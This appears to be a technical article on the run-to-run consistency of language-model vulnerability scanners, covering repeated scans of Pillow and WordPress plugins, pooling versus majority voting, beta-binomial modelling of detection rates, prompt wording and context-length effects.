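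The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93.1% of the 8,115 places. This rate is much higher than 56 locations out of 243 because most of the places were harmless-looking code that the model dismissed every time. A developer sees only the places that the model flags, and it was much less consistent on those. To interpret a claim that a model is "93% consistent", a reader therefore needs to know whether the figure covers all the code or only the findings.

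The changes were also clustered. The system groups places in the code that share a rule and a file, and one agent judges each group. The 509 places whose verdict switched between "buggy" and "false positive" were in only 153 of the 1,345 groups, and verdicts within a group tended to switch together. This suggests that one change in the agent's reasoning often altered several verdicts.

Some findings were based on several judgements in the same run, because more than one suspicious place led to the same location. Of these, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of findings based on a single judgement. A team could use this difference to guess, without another run, which findings are stable.

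At least some of the unstable findings were real. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose an old version of Pillow with 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. The fixed rules passed only five of these to the model, which reported four of them at least once in the ten runs, but only one in a typical run. The researchers did not test the other findings by running the program, so many may be false alarms. In a test with a newer model, experts reviewed the findings. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that searches for flaws in the firmware of security chips, which check that a computer starts only authorised software. The team ran it five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash on part of Caliptra, an open-source design of this kind for data centres. The runs reported 25 distinct issues, of which 3 appeared every time and 16 only once.

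Experts who maintain Caliptra reviewed all 24 findings from the first three runs. After the researchers settled 6 disputed cases, all 24 counted as real. The findings covered 16 distinct issues, and the published counts imply that at least 11 of these appeared in only one of the three runs. Most of the unstable findings were therefore real flaws, and a team that discarded every finding that did not recur would have missed them.

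This result may not hold for a simpler setup. Mjolnir has a separate agent that rejects doubtful findings before anyone sees them, so the one-off findings of a model with a plain prompt are probably worse. The experts also found the cases hard to judge. Across all the configurations in the study, 56 findings were each labelled by two or more experts, who agreed only 51% of the time.

The number of findings can vary widely too. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), an early test, reports that one prompt produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings in three runs on the same application. The task was to find places where a user can reach another person's records by changing an identifier in a request, a flaw similar to the missing check in the order page. The three lists overlapped only partly. In a second application, only the first of three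 runs reported a missing permission check on searches.

The low counts probably reflect missed flaws, because in Semgrep's main experiment Claude Code reported ten flaws of this type in the application that gave 3, 6 and 11 findings, and Semgrep's researchers confirmed all ten. The repeated scans are over a year old and covered only three applications. Semgrep also has a commercial reason to publicise the problem, because it sells a static analyser and a product that combines the analyser with a model. In *3.5x more true positives* (2026), which promotes the combined product, Semgrep says inconsistent results are one of the most common complaints it hears about scanning with models alone.

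### Known flaws in four WordPress plugins

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four plugins for WordPress, the software behind over 40% of all websites. The plugins range from 12,000 to 352,000 lines of code, and each has one publicly documented vulnerability. The researchers, who have no stake in a scanning product, confirmed that a visitor without an account could exploit each one.

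Six models received five prompts for each of four plugins in each of three runs, which produced 360 reports. A report counted as a success if it contained the known vulnerability. The table shows each model's success rate over the 20 combinations of prompt and plugin in each run. The last column gives the share of combinations with the same outcome, found or missed, in all three runs.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Overall | Same outcome in all three runs |
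|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 48% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

A steady score can hide changes in what a model finds. Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in 7 of the 20 combinations in each run, but its outcome changed between runs in half of the combinations. It was finding different flaws, or finding them with different prompts.

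Claude's score rose by 15 percentage points between the first and second runs, although the researchers had not deliberately changed the model, prompts or code. A team that had rewritten its prompt between those runs might have attributed the increase to the new wording. The experiment took several weeks because the researchers used cheap subscriptions with usage limits, so unannounced changes by the providers may account for some of the differences between runs.

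Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also had the most combinations in which it never found the vulnerability. Going by the percentages, it found the flaw in all three runs for 9 combinations, missed it in all three for 10, and varied in one. Claude found the flaw every time in 10 combinations, missed it every time in 5, and varied in the other 5. Claude was less consistent mainly because it sometimes found flaws that Gemini always missed, so its results are better for a security team.

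All five combinations in which Claude always failed involved one plugin, Responsive Lightbox. No model found its vulnerability in any of the 90 runs. The vulnerability is stored cross-site scripting, which here lets an attacker post a comment containing a script that then runs in other visitors' browsers. The plugin escapes text by replacing characters that a browser could read as code. It then edits the resulting link by searching for a text pattern, which can make the escaped text dangerous again.

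According to their reasoning logs, models that reached the vulnerable lines concluded that the escaping made an attack impossible. The vulnerability also requires a setting that is off by default, so some models may have ignored that part of the code. Neef and colleagues confirmed that the published attack still worked on the version they had tested. Six models from five developers systematically missed the vulnerability, so repeating the scan or switching to another of these models would not have helped.

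The study covers only four known vulnerabilities, so small differences between models' scores mean little. The researchers didn't have time to check the more than 1,600 findings in the reports, so they could not measure precision. They also ran the free edition of Semgrep's analyser on the same plugins, and it found none of the four vulnerabilities.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

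The five prompts in the WordPress study ranged from "Find vuln." with a few ground rules to a detailed role description with a four-step procedure. Two named the type of flaw in the plugin, such as SQL injection. The others either asked for the ten most common kinds of web vulnerability or did not specify a type.

Naming the type of flaw in the prompt generally helped. A short prompt that named it gave the best results for three of the six models, and Claude did best with the two prompts that named it. The exception was MiniMax, which did worst with the long prompt that named the type and best with a short general one. Making a prompt longer and more detailed had little effect overall. In practice, a reviewer doesn't know in advance which type of flaw a program contains, but Neef and colleagues point out that a team can run the same prompt once for each common type.

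A prompt can also raise detection simply by making the model more likely to label code vulnerable. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in five small open-weight models. The study gave each model 6,074 code samples, about half from before a security fix and half from after, and asked whether each was vulnerable. It changed only the prompt, keeping the settings and random seed fixed.

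With a bare question, the model CodeLlama flagged 86.5% of the vulnerable code samples. When the prompt told it to reason at length only if the code was complicated, it flagged 27.9%. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that were actually vulnerable, was 49.2% both times. Flagging samples at random would have been about as precise, since about half of them were vulnerable. Gemma flagged 6% of the vulnerable samples with the bare question and 42% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For most of the models, precision stayed close to 50% whatever the prompt, so the wording changed how often they answered "vulnerable" but hardly improved their ability to tell flawed code from repaired code.

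Camarato and colleagues normally told the models to give the verdict before the explanation. When they reversed the order on a smaller sample, the share of replies without a usable verdict rose from 9% to 33%. A program that collects the verdicts might record such a reply as "nothing found", even though the model has not judged the code safe.

These models have about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the ones in the WordPress study, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Some evidence also suggests that naming the flaw type does more than make models readier to report flaws. Claude and the Qwen models reported fewer findings when the prompt named the type, yet models found more of the known flaws on average with such prompts. Greater readiness to report would by itself have produced more findings. The WordPress study gives no precision figures, however, so this evidence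 isn't conclusive.

Sensitivity to small changes in the input is an old problem. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) reported inconsistent answers from eight models and showed that renaming a variable or adding a library function could lead even GPT-4 to a wrong answer.

### Why incident analysis looks more stable

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found little variation between runs in a related task, security incident analysis. This means working out what an attacker did from traces such as recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory and log files. The benchmark has 25 incidents and 229 questions, such as which address had scanned the network for openings. The researchers ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task, at temperature zero and with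 a fixed seed.

The scores varied little between runs in most categories. Claude was steadier than GPT-4o, whose results fluctuated more on medium and hard tasks. The models didn't always use the same commands for similar questions, and Jajodia and colleagues warn that a single wrong command can change the outcome.

This result concerns average scores, which were fairly steady in the code-scanning studies too, so it conflicts with the other results less than it seems to. In Snyk's benchmark, the standard deviation of the overall score ranged from 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points across configurations, but half of the unmatched findings appeared only once. The scores for incident analysis don't show whether the models answered the same questions correctly each time.

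Answers to a question about an address may also be more stable because the question has one short answer, which a model can reach in several ways. A request to find all the flaws in a program leaves open where to look, what counts as a flaw and when to stop. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of task using the same models and the same measure, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Both models that Jajodia and colleagues ran repeatedly are also old now.

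### When a finding disappears

Software that tracks security findings often relies on scans being repeatable. Aikido's platform, for example, moves an issue from "Open" to "Solved" when the latest scan no longer detects it, according to its help page *Why Was an Issue Marked as Solved*. This rule makes sense for an analyser that gives the same output on the same code. If a team applies it to a model's findings, a flaw can be marked as solved because the model missed it on the latest scan, even though the code hasn't changed.

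According to Semgrep, a later scan then finds the flaw again, the tracking system treats it as new, and developers receive a second ticket for the same problem. The duplicate is annoying, but the time before it arrives is more dangerous, because nobody works on a flaw that the system lists as solved.

Suppose a model reports the injection in the order page with probability $p$ in each scan, and the scans are independent. The chance that one scan reports the flaw and the next one misses it is

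$$p(1-p).$$

If the model reports the flaw in 60% of scans ($p$ = 60%), this chance is 24%. With weekly scans, the system would mark the flaw as solved about 12 times a year even though nobody had changed the code. At 95%, this would still happen two or three times a year.

If a programmer tries to fix the injection and fails, the next scan still has the same 40% chance of reporting nothing. One clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked, and sending the attack to the repaired page is a much better test.

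New findings can also be misleading. If a flaw is first reported after a code change, the change seems to have caused it, but the flaw may have been there for years. A team that blocks changes whenever the number of findings rises would then block a harmless change.

According to Anthropic's documentation for its security scanner, two scans of the same code can produce different findings. Each report therefore records the code version and the settings. If a flaw is missing from a later scan, a team can use this record to check whether anyone has edited the relevant code since the last scan that reported it. If nobody has, the finding should stay open until a person or a test shows that it was a false alarm.

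## How far does running the model again help?

If a model misses a flaw by chance, another run may find it. A team that scans the same code several times must decide how to treat findings that appear in only some of the runs. It can *pool* the runs by keeping everything that any run reported, which finds more of the flaws, or take a *vote* by keeping only what most runs reported, which removes more of the false alarms. Neither method finds a flaw that every run misses.

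### Pooling and voting

Suppose a model reports a certain flaw with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all $k$ runs miss it is $(1-p)^k$, so the pooled runs find it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 30%, five pooled runs find the flaw 83% of the time. A majority vote needs at least three of the five runs to report it, which has the probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j},$$

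or 16%. The team would have done better with a single run.

Adding runs makes the majority vote worse in this case. The share of runs that report the flaw settles near 30% and rarely gets above half, so with eleven runs a majority vote finds the flaw 8% of the time, while pooling finds it 98% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They illustrate it with 500 competition mathematics problems, which the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered 256 times each. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and that figure hardly changed after about 64 answers per problem.

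Voting is even more likely to reject a correct security verdict. In the mathematics test, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but on many others the right answer was still the most common because the wrong ones were spread over many values. A verdict on code is either "vulnerable" or "safe", so all the wrong verdicts are the same, and a majority vote detects a flaw only if more than half of the runs report it.

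The same calculation applies to false alarms. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and 200 harmless places, and the model reports each flaw in 30% of its runs and flags each harmless place in 10%. The table gives the average result of each rule.

| Rule for keeping a finding | Real flaws kept (of 20) | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in a single run | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| Reported in at least 1 of 5 runs (pooling) | 17 | 82 | 17% |
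| Reported in at least 2 of 5 runs | 9 | 16 | 37% |
| Reported in at least 3 of 5 runs (majority) | 3 | 2 | 66% |

Pooling the reports from five runs finds nearly three times as many flaws as a single run but raises four times as many false alarms. Keeping only what at least two of the five runs report finds more flaws than a single run and raises fewer false alarms, so a team that can run the model five times isn't limited to pooling everything or taking a majority.

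Voting across repeated runs works only if false alarms recur less often than real flaws do. In the benchmark by Tal and colleagues, every run reported the same false SQL injection, so no vote would remove it.

Votes among different agents or models have the same weakness. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that wrongly flagged 86 of 102 repaired code samples. A weighted vote among the agents reduced the false-alarm rate to 35%, but recall fell to 38%, below every other system in the comparison. The vote flagged vulnerable and repaired code almost equally often, so it did very little to distinguish them. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), a finding needed agreement from at least six models. This rule reduced false alarms on repaired code but also discarded CVE-2009-0747, a subtle input-validation flaw that only a few models had detected.

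Pooling and voting also require deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw. If runs cite different lines for the same flaw, a program that compares exact line numbers may list it several times in the pool and discard it in the vote.

Another option is to have the model review its own findings in a second run. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested this with 24 configurations, each a model with the software that runs it, on a production code base whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. After each scan, the same model judged its findings in a new session. A later review of 1,232 rejected reports classified 680 as real. Often the model had kept another report of the same defect, so the defect was not lost. With duplicates removed, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, or about one in ten.

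### When some flaws are harder than others

The pooling formula uses one probability for every flaw, but some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of a program's flaws are easy and half are hard, and a model finds each easy flaw in 60% of its runs but never finds the hard ones. It finds 30% of the flaws per run on average, so the formula predicts that five pooled runs will find 83%. They would find about 49% on average, which is nearly all the easy flaws and none of the hard ones. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula always overstates the benefit of repetition when it uses an average over flaws of unequal difficulty.

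The *beta-binomial model* allows for this. It draws a detection rate at random from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then treats the runs as independent at that rate. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its average is $p=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Their sum, written $\kappa$, controls the spread. A large $\kappa$ keeps the rates close to the average, while a small one pushes many of them towards 0 or 1. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, accordingly write the parameters as $\kappa p$ and $\kappa(1-p)$. The chance that all $k$ runs miss a flaw is then

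$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\kappa(1-p)+i}{\kappa+i}.$$

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper from AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection, estimates $\kappa$ at about 6.8. The researchers chose 50 CVEs because models detected them in some runs and missed them in others. They then ran 50 models ten times on each CVE, for 25,000 runs in all.

With that value and an average rate of 30%, the first run misses a flaw with probability 4.76/6.8, or 70%, as before. But a miss suggests that the flaw may be one of the harder ones. After one miss, the probability of a second is 5.76/7.8, so the chance that the second run finds the flaw drops to 26%. After eight misses, the ninth run has a 14% chance of finding it. Multiplying the nine miss probabilities gives a 13% chance that all nine runs miss the flaw, compared with 4% if the runs were independent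 at a fixed rate of 30%. It would take about twenty runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 4%.

This spread could arise because a model's detection rate for a given flaw changes from one batch of runs to the next, or because the rate is fixed but higher or lower than the model's general ability and the flaw's general difficulty would suggest. The AISLE data cannot separate these explanations because they include only one batch of ten runs for each model and CVE. The mathematics data that Bay and Yearick used can separate them because they include five separate sessions for each problem. In those data, the success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and almost all of the spread was between problems.

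If security findings behave the same way, a team that had measured a 30% rate on this particular flaw could trust the 4% figure. The 13% figure is safer for a team looking for unknown flaws, because it has no such measurement.

The extra spread also affects comparisons between tools. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted the beta-binomial model to results from a mathematics competition and a test of tool use. The agents' ranking barely changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty of the scores. A small gap between two scanners that each ran once may therefore be due to chance.

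Finding no problem in a few runs is weak evidence that there is none. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows this for unsafe answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, answered 4,923 prompts five times each, and an automated judge labelled none of the answers unsafe. In a separate test with 150 answers per prompt, the judge labelled at least one answer unsafe for 790 of these prompts. Some of the 790 may be labelling errors, since the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample and one wrong label in 150 is enough to add a prompt to the count. But the conclusion also follows from arithmetic, because a model that reports a flaw in 5% of its runs has a 77% chance of missing it in all of five runs.

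### What ten identical scans of Pillow recovered

Wu and colleagues' ten scans of the image library Pillow are a good test of pooling because only the model's judgement varied. To create the rules for their system, BugStone-E2E, they surveyed 19,325 high-severity CVEs from 2022 to 2026, found and verified 2,710 code changes that had fixed one, and derived 1,033 rules from those changes. One rule, based on 13 CVEs in Python projects, covers functions such as `os.system`, which runs text as an operating-system command. The rule is to check whether outside data can reach such a function without proper quoting.

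BugStone-E2E starts a scan by listing every call that matches a rule, without using a model. Simple checks then remove the clearly harmless calls. The model reviews the rest in small groups, and it can look up callers and follow the data before giving a verdict with evidence from the code. Later stages try to trigger each finding in a running program and write a patch, but the ten Pillow scans stopped before those stages.

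In Pillow, the rules matched 30,594 places, and the filter removed 21,584 of them. Merging duplicates left 8,115 candidates. GPT-5 mini reported 243 of these locations over the ten scans. When one scan left out a location that another had reported, the model had almost always changed its verdict to "false positive". None of the omissions came from a crashed or failed task.

A typical scan recovered 55% of the 243 locations. Averaged over all possible choices of scans, three scans together recovered 76% and five recovered 86%. The second scan added 32 locations on average, the third added 18, and each later scan added fewer. If every location had had the same 55% chance of being found, three scans would have recovered 91%. The actual figure was lower because some locations were harder to find than others, as the beta-binomial model describes.

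Ten scans did not complete the list either. Wu and colleagues applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and calculated that this setup would eventually flag about 302 locations. By that estimate, the ten scans had found about 80% of them. Nobody tested the locations, so it is unknown how many are real flaws.

### Misses that repetition cannot fix

Recall on known flaws was much lower than these percentages suggest. Only five of the 21 vulnerabilities later disclosed in this version of Pillow reached the model. The filter wrongly removed two, and the rules matched no code for the other fourteen. For eight of those fourteen, BugStone-E2E had no rule for that type of weakness.

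These sixteen are systematic misses, so a thousand more scans would not have found any of them. Repetition did help with the other five, and the ten scans together found four of those. Even perfect judgement could not have raised recall above five out of 21.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues compared several setups on an old version of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. They checked each setup's findings against 64 vulnerabilities that the developers later fixed, and counted a match when a finding named the right file and function. BugStone-E2E found 33 with GPT-5 mini, and adding the results of a second model, Kimi-K2.5, brought the total to 35. Three other harnesses, running GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, found 22, 15 and 3. Together, these three found eight vulnerabilities that BugStone-E2E had missed with both models.

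Changing the harness therefore added more here than changing only the model, although the other harnesses also used different models. None of the harnesses found the remaining 21 vulnerabilities. Four of these were in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the harnesses could parse. Another allowed wolfSSL to use the same nonce (a number that an encryption scheme may use only once) for successive messages. Each call looks correct by itself, so a rule that flags individual calls cannot describe this fault.

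### Another model instead of another run

Repetition is often cheaper with a small model. Wu and colleagues also gave the 8,115 Pillow candidates to six other models, once each.

| Model | Locations reported | Cost of one scan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (average of ten scans) | 134 | $161 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 125 | $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 121 | $869 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | $900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | $575 |
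| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $330 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | run on own hardware |

One GPT-5 mini scan included 78% of the locations that GPT-5.5 reported, about the same as the 79% overlap between two GPT-5 mini scans. The ten GPT-5 mini scans together included 97% to 99% of the locations that GPT-5.5 and the two GPT-5.6 models each reported. Five GPT-5 mini scans would cost about $805 and report around 208 locations, compared with 127 for a single $900 scan with GPT-5.5.

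These figures measure agreement between models, not whether their findings are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight locations, which could mean excessive caution or high precision. If most of GPT-5 mini's findings were false alarms, its larger total would only give reviewers more work.

Cheap models have a much greater advantage in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*. The target was at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the 50 CVEs. The strongest model found 26.7 per run on average and needed $41 of repeated scanning to reach the target. A mixture of cheap models reached it for under $1. But the set contained only CVEs that models sometimes detect, so enough attempts would eventually find nearly all of them. Real code also contains flaws that no model in the mixture can find. And the target doesn't measure false alarms, which a mixture could easily increase.

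The saving was smaller on AISLE's other benchmark, which did not select CVEs this way. Simecek and colleagues collected 95 CVEs that AISLE's own analyser had discovered in eight open-source projects. They ran ten small or inexpensive models four times each on the code from before the fixes. Each model received the files that contained the flaw, with a median of 911 lines, so it didn't have to search the whole project. A detection counted only if it described the same code path, cause, attack condition and effect as the CVE.

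On average, a single run found 68% of what the same model found in four runs. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs in four runs. One run from each of the four best models would find 68 on average, only three more. The researchers picked those four models after seeing the results, which slightly overstates the benefit of mixing models. Twelve runs spread over three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while the four Luna runs cost $128.

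Changing the model therefore helped in this benchmark but added almost nothing to ten GPT-5 mini scans of Pillow. The difference may come from the task. BugStone-E2E gives the model one suspicious call and a narrow question, so different models tend to give the same answers. A model that reads whole files must also select which code to examine, and models may well differ more in that selection.

Results from the production code base support this reading, because the models had to look through whole files there too. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their 24 configurations twice and confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best configuration, which used the open-weight model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs. Each of 38 vulnerabilities was found by only one model. For most models, a single run found on average 68% to 91% of what both runs found together, so the second run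 added a moderate amount. Price predicted results poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5 vulnerabilities per run at $0.11 each, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.5 at $1.34 each.

### Changing what the model is shown

If several models miss the same flaw, the cause may be the input. Simecek and colleagues had a model write a briefing before each scan in one half of their experiment. The briefing described the component's purpose, where outside data enters and the checks along the way, and it could include the results of up to three searches of the project. With the briefing, the number of CVEs that all ten models missed fell from 16 to 11. Total detections rose only from 493 to 514 out of a possible 950, which could be chance, and the number of distinct findings to review rose from 1,664 to 2,088.

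Adding more context can also displace something more useful. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models a minimal prompt, then a detailed one that listed vulnerability types and advised on avoiding false alarms. In a third version, they added a map of which functions call which, built with the analyser CodeQL. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call map |
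|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the difference between the minimal prompt and the version with the map, which is large for the weaker models and zero for GPT-5.5. For every model except Gemma, the weakest, the detailed prompt alone did better than the version with the map, so the improvement for those models came from the prompt, and the map may even have hurt their results. However, the GLM-5.1 runs with the detailed prompt alone cost almost three times as much as those with the map, so that model may have done better simply because it worked longer. With two runs per cell, differences of a few vulnerabilities mean little.

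A team can find out whether more runs would help by repeatedly scanning an old version of its code that contains flaws it has since fixed. If only some runs find a given flaw, more runs are worthwhile. It makes sense to pool the findings if someone can check the extra ones, and to stop when another run no longer adds enough real flaws to justify the review. The extra runs need not cover all the code equally. In the test of unsafe answers, Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the apparently safe prompts by their similarity to known failures and other features of the text, and the top tenth contained a quarter of the hidden failures. Ranking files by their similarity to code with known flaws might work similarly, but the study did not test that.

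If repeated runs never report a flaw, the easiest thing to try is a different model, particularly if the model has to choose where to look. If that fails, the team should check whether the vulnerable code reached the model. The file may have been missing from the prompt, a filter may have removed the vulnerable section, or the instructions may have excluded that type of flaw. In Pillow, adding rules for the types of weakness that had none could have shown the model up to eight more of the 21 known vulnerabilities, twice as many as it found in ten scans.

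## Why do models miss flaws in long code?

A large program may not fit in a model's context window, so the model never reads some of the code. But models also miss flaws in code that does fit, and they tend to miss more as the input gets longer. Larger windows let models read more code but don't necessarily fix this second problem, since some of the clearest declines in performance appeared in inputs that filled only a small part of the window.

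### When the code does not fit

The largest WordPress plugin that Neef and colleagues scanned has 352,000 lines, or about 3.5 million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. A context window of one million tokens holds less than a third of that, and it also has to fit the instructions, the model's reasoning and its report.

If a harness cuts off code that does not fit in the model's input, it may discard the vulnerable lines, and the report will look the same as one for safe code. One remedy is to choose more carefully which code to give the model. *Learning to Focus* (2025) describes a system that learns from past security fixes which regions of code tend to matter, then provides a short extract built around them. This significantly improved detection for several models.

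Agents avoid the limit by reading only some of the files, but they can miss a flaw if they never open the file that contains it. In Snyk's *Testing AI driven vuln research*, Claude Opus 4.7 searched four projects with almost no guidance. It found the vulnerability in the smallest, a login library of about 7,000 lines, and missed those in the other three. The average cost was $0.92 for the smallest project and $1.52 for the most expensive, a large application. Since the cost rose so little, the agent probably read a much smaller share of the larger projects. However, four projects are too few to establish a trend, and the small library also had a narrower purpose than the others.

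Dividing the work among several agents makes the capacity limit less important. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a system that gives each sub-agent only the context it needs for its task. The system used two models with windows of one million tokens, and none of its runs reached 800,000 tokens, even on Wireshark, a network traffic analyser whose 2.1 million lines of code would come to roughly 21 million tokens.

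### When an agent summarises what it has read

Code-Augur would have compacted its history at 800,000 tokens. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of an agent's work with a summary, freeing space in the context window so the agent can continue.

A summary has to leave out details, and it may not yet be clear which ones will matter. Suppose an agent reads the order page early in a scan and finds that the customer's name comes straight from the visitor's request. If its summary records only that the page "looks up orders by customer", the agent may later treat the name as safe when it reaches another function that uses it. The agent could reopen the file, but nothing in the summary would prompt it to do so.

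Code-Augur never reached its threshold, so its results can't show how many flaws agents miss because of such summaries. An agent that keeps its full history avoids this loss but accumulates code it no longer needs. In Pizzey's *A 0-day vending machine*, an engineer at the security company Intruder reports that an agent told to find problems in a large code base tries to read every file, and that its context window is full of unrelated code by the halfway point. This is a practitioner's impression without measurements, and Intruder sells scanning.

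### Why a model can overlook code in its window

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called *attention* to combine information from different parts of the input. At each step, the network gives every earlier token a relevance score and converts the scores into weights with softmax, the formula that also produces the probabilities for the next token. The weights add up to one, so the tokens compete for them. For example, suppose one important token scores 8 points higher than each of $n$ irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then

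$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+n},$$

where $e^8$ is about 2,981. With 3,000 irrelevant tokens, the important one gets half of the total weight. With 27,000 it gets 10%, and with 100,000 only 3%. To keep half of the weight at 100,000 tokens, its lead would have to grow from 8 points to about 11.5.

The example is much simpler than a real model, which computes many sets of attention weights in every layer. Training can also teach a model to give irrelevant tokens very low scores, and so to overcome dilution at least partly.

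Irrelevant code is harder to ignore when it resembles the code that matters. A shop's website might have forty database queries, one that pastes in the visitor's text and thirty-nine that are correctly parameterised. All forty contain similar words, so a model looking for SQL injection has many near matches to examine.

*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) documents this kind of distraction in models that fix bugs. Related code that had nothing to do with the cause sometimes drew the model away from the real fault. Extra context also encouraged unnecessary changes when the bug was simple. One bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library, involved comparing zero with a Boolean constant. With broader context, the model produced a speculative redesign instead of a targeted fix. In other cases, the model needed the additional code to understand the bug, so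 a shorter prompt isn't always better.

Training may also contribute. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) points out that models initially train on relatively short texts and that a larger context window does not guarantee good performance on long ones. A model that has rarely had to connect two lines 50,000 tokens apart may do so poorly, even if both fit in its window. The experiments below measure how performance changes with length but do not separate these causes.

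### Flaws near the end of a file

*Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested whether a flaw's position in a file affects whether models find it. The study used 794 files, each with a publicly catalogued SQL injection, path traversal or cross-site scripting vulnerability. Six models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, received one file at a time. The prompt named the type of flaw and asked for the vulnerable line. An answer counted as correct if the security fix had changed the line the model named.

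The models were less likely to find flaws in larger files or further from the beginning of a file. But real files differ in many ways, and a flaw can only be far from the beginning if the file is long. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with 15 of the vulnerabilities, five of each type. They put each vulnerable function into files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters and moved it down in steps of 500 characters. Other code from the same file or project filled the remaining space. Each model examined every version five times.

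The models were again less likely to detect flaws in larger files and flaws farther from the beginning, and position had the stronger effect. In the largest files, they concentrated on the beginning and largely ignored the end. Sovrano and colleagues call this "lost in the end", in contrast to the better-known "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use the beginning and end of a long text well but overlook information in the middle.

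The size of the context window cannot explain why most of these models miss flaws in long code. A file of 25,000 characters is about 6,400 tokens, or 5% of the window of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 already had difficulty detecting SQL injection in code longer than 4,000 characters, or around a hundred lines.

The lines that models wrongly named were spread fairly evenly in files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters, but were mostly near the beginning in the two larger sizes. Catalogued vulnerabilities are usually in the first 10,000 characters of a file, so Sovrano and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to use position as a shortcut, though they did not test this possible cause.

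The answer format may have contributed too. The prompt asked for a single vulnerable line, so a model that named a suspicious line near the top could not also report the real flaw further down. Long files contain more suspicious lines, and some of those in the added code may have been real flaws. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models tend to name early lines, but weaker evidence that they cannot detect a flaw in a late one. A prompt that asks for every flaw might produce a smaller effect.

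Sovrano and colleagues also cut the real files into pieces and submitted each piece separately. With the best piece size for each model and type of flaw, recall rose by an average of 37% relative to whole files. GPT-3.5's recall on cross-site scripting rose from 19% to 38%, while GPT-4's recall on path traversal rose only from 60% to 66%. Part of the gain may come from letting the model answer once per piece instead of once per file. False alarms also increased, often because the code that cleaned the input was in a different piece.

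### Why other studies found no such effect

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found no pattern in recall by where a flaw appeared in the code, in an experiment reported in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI coding tools. They gave single functions in C, C++ and Java to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which are newer than those in the "lost in the end" study. For each language, they sampled 100 vulnerable and 100 sound functions in each of four length groups, from under 30 lines to 90 or more. Detection in C and C++ improved as functions got longer. The researchers suggest that longer functions give a model more clues.

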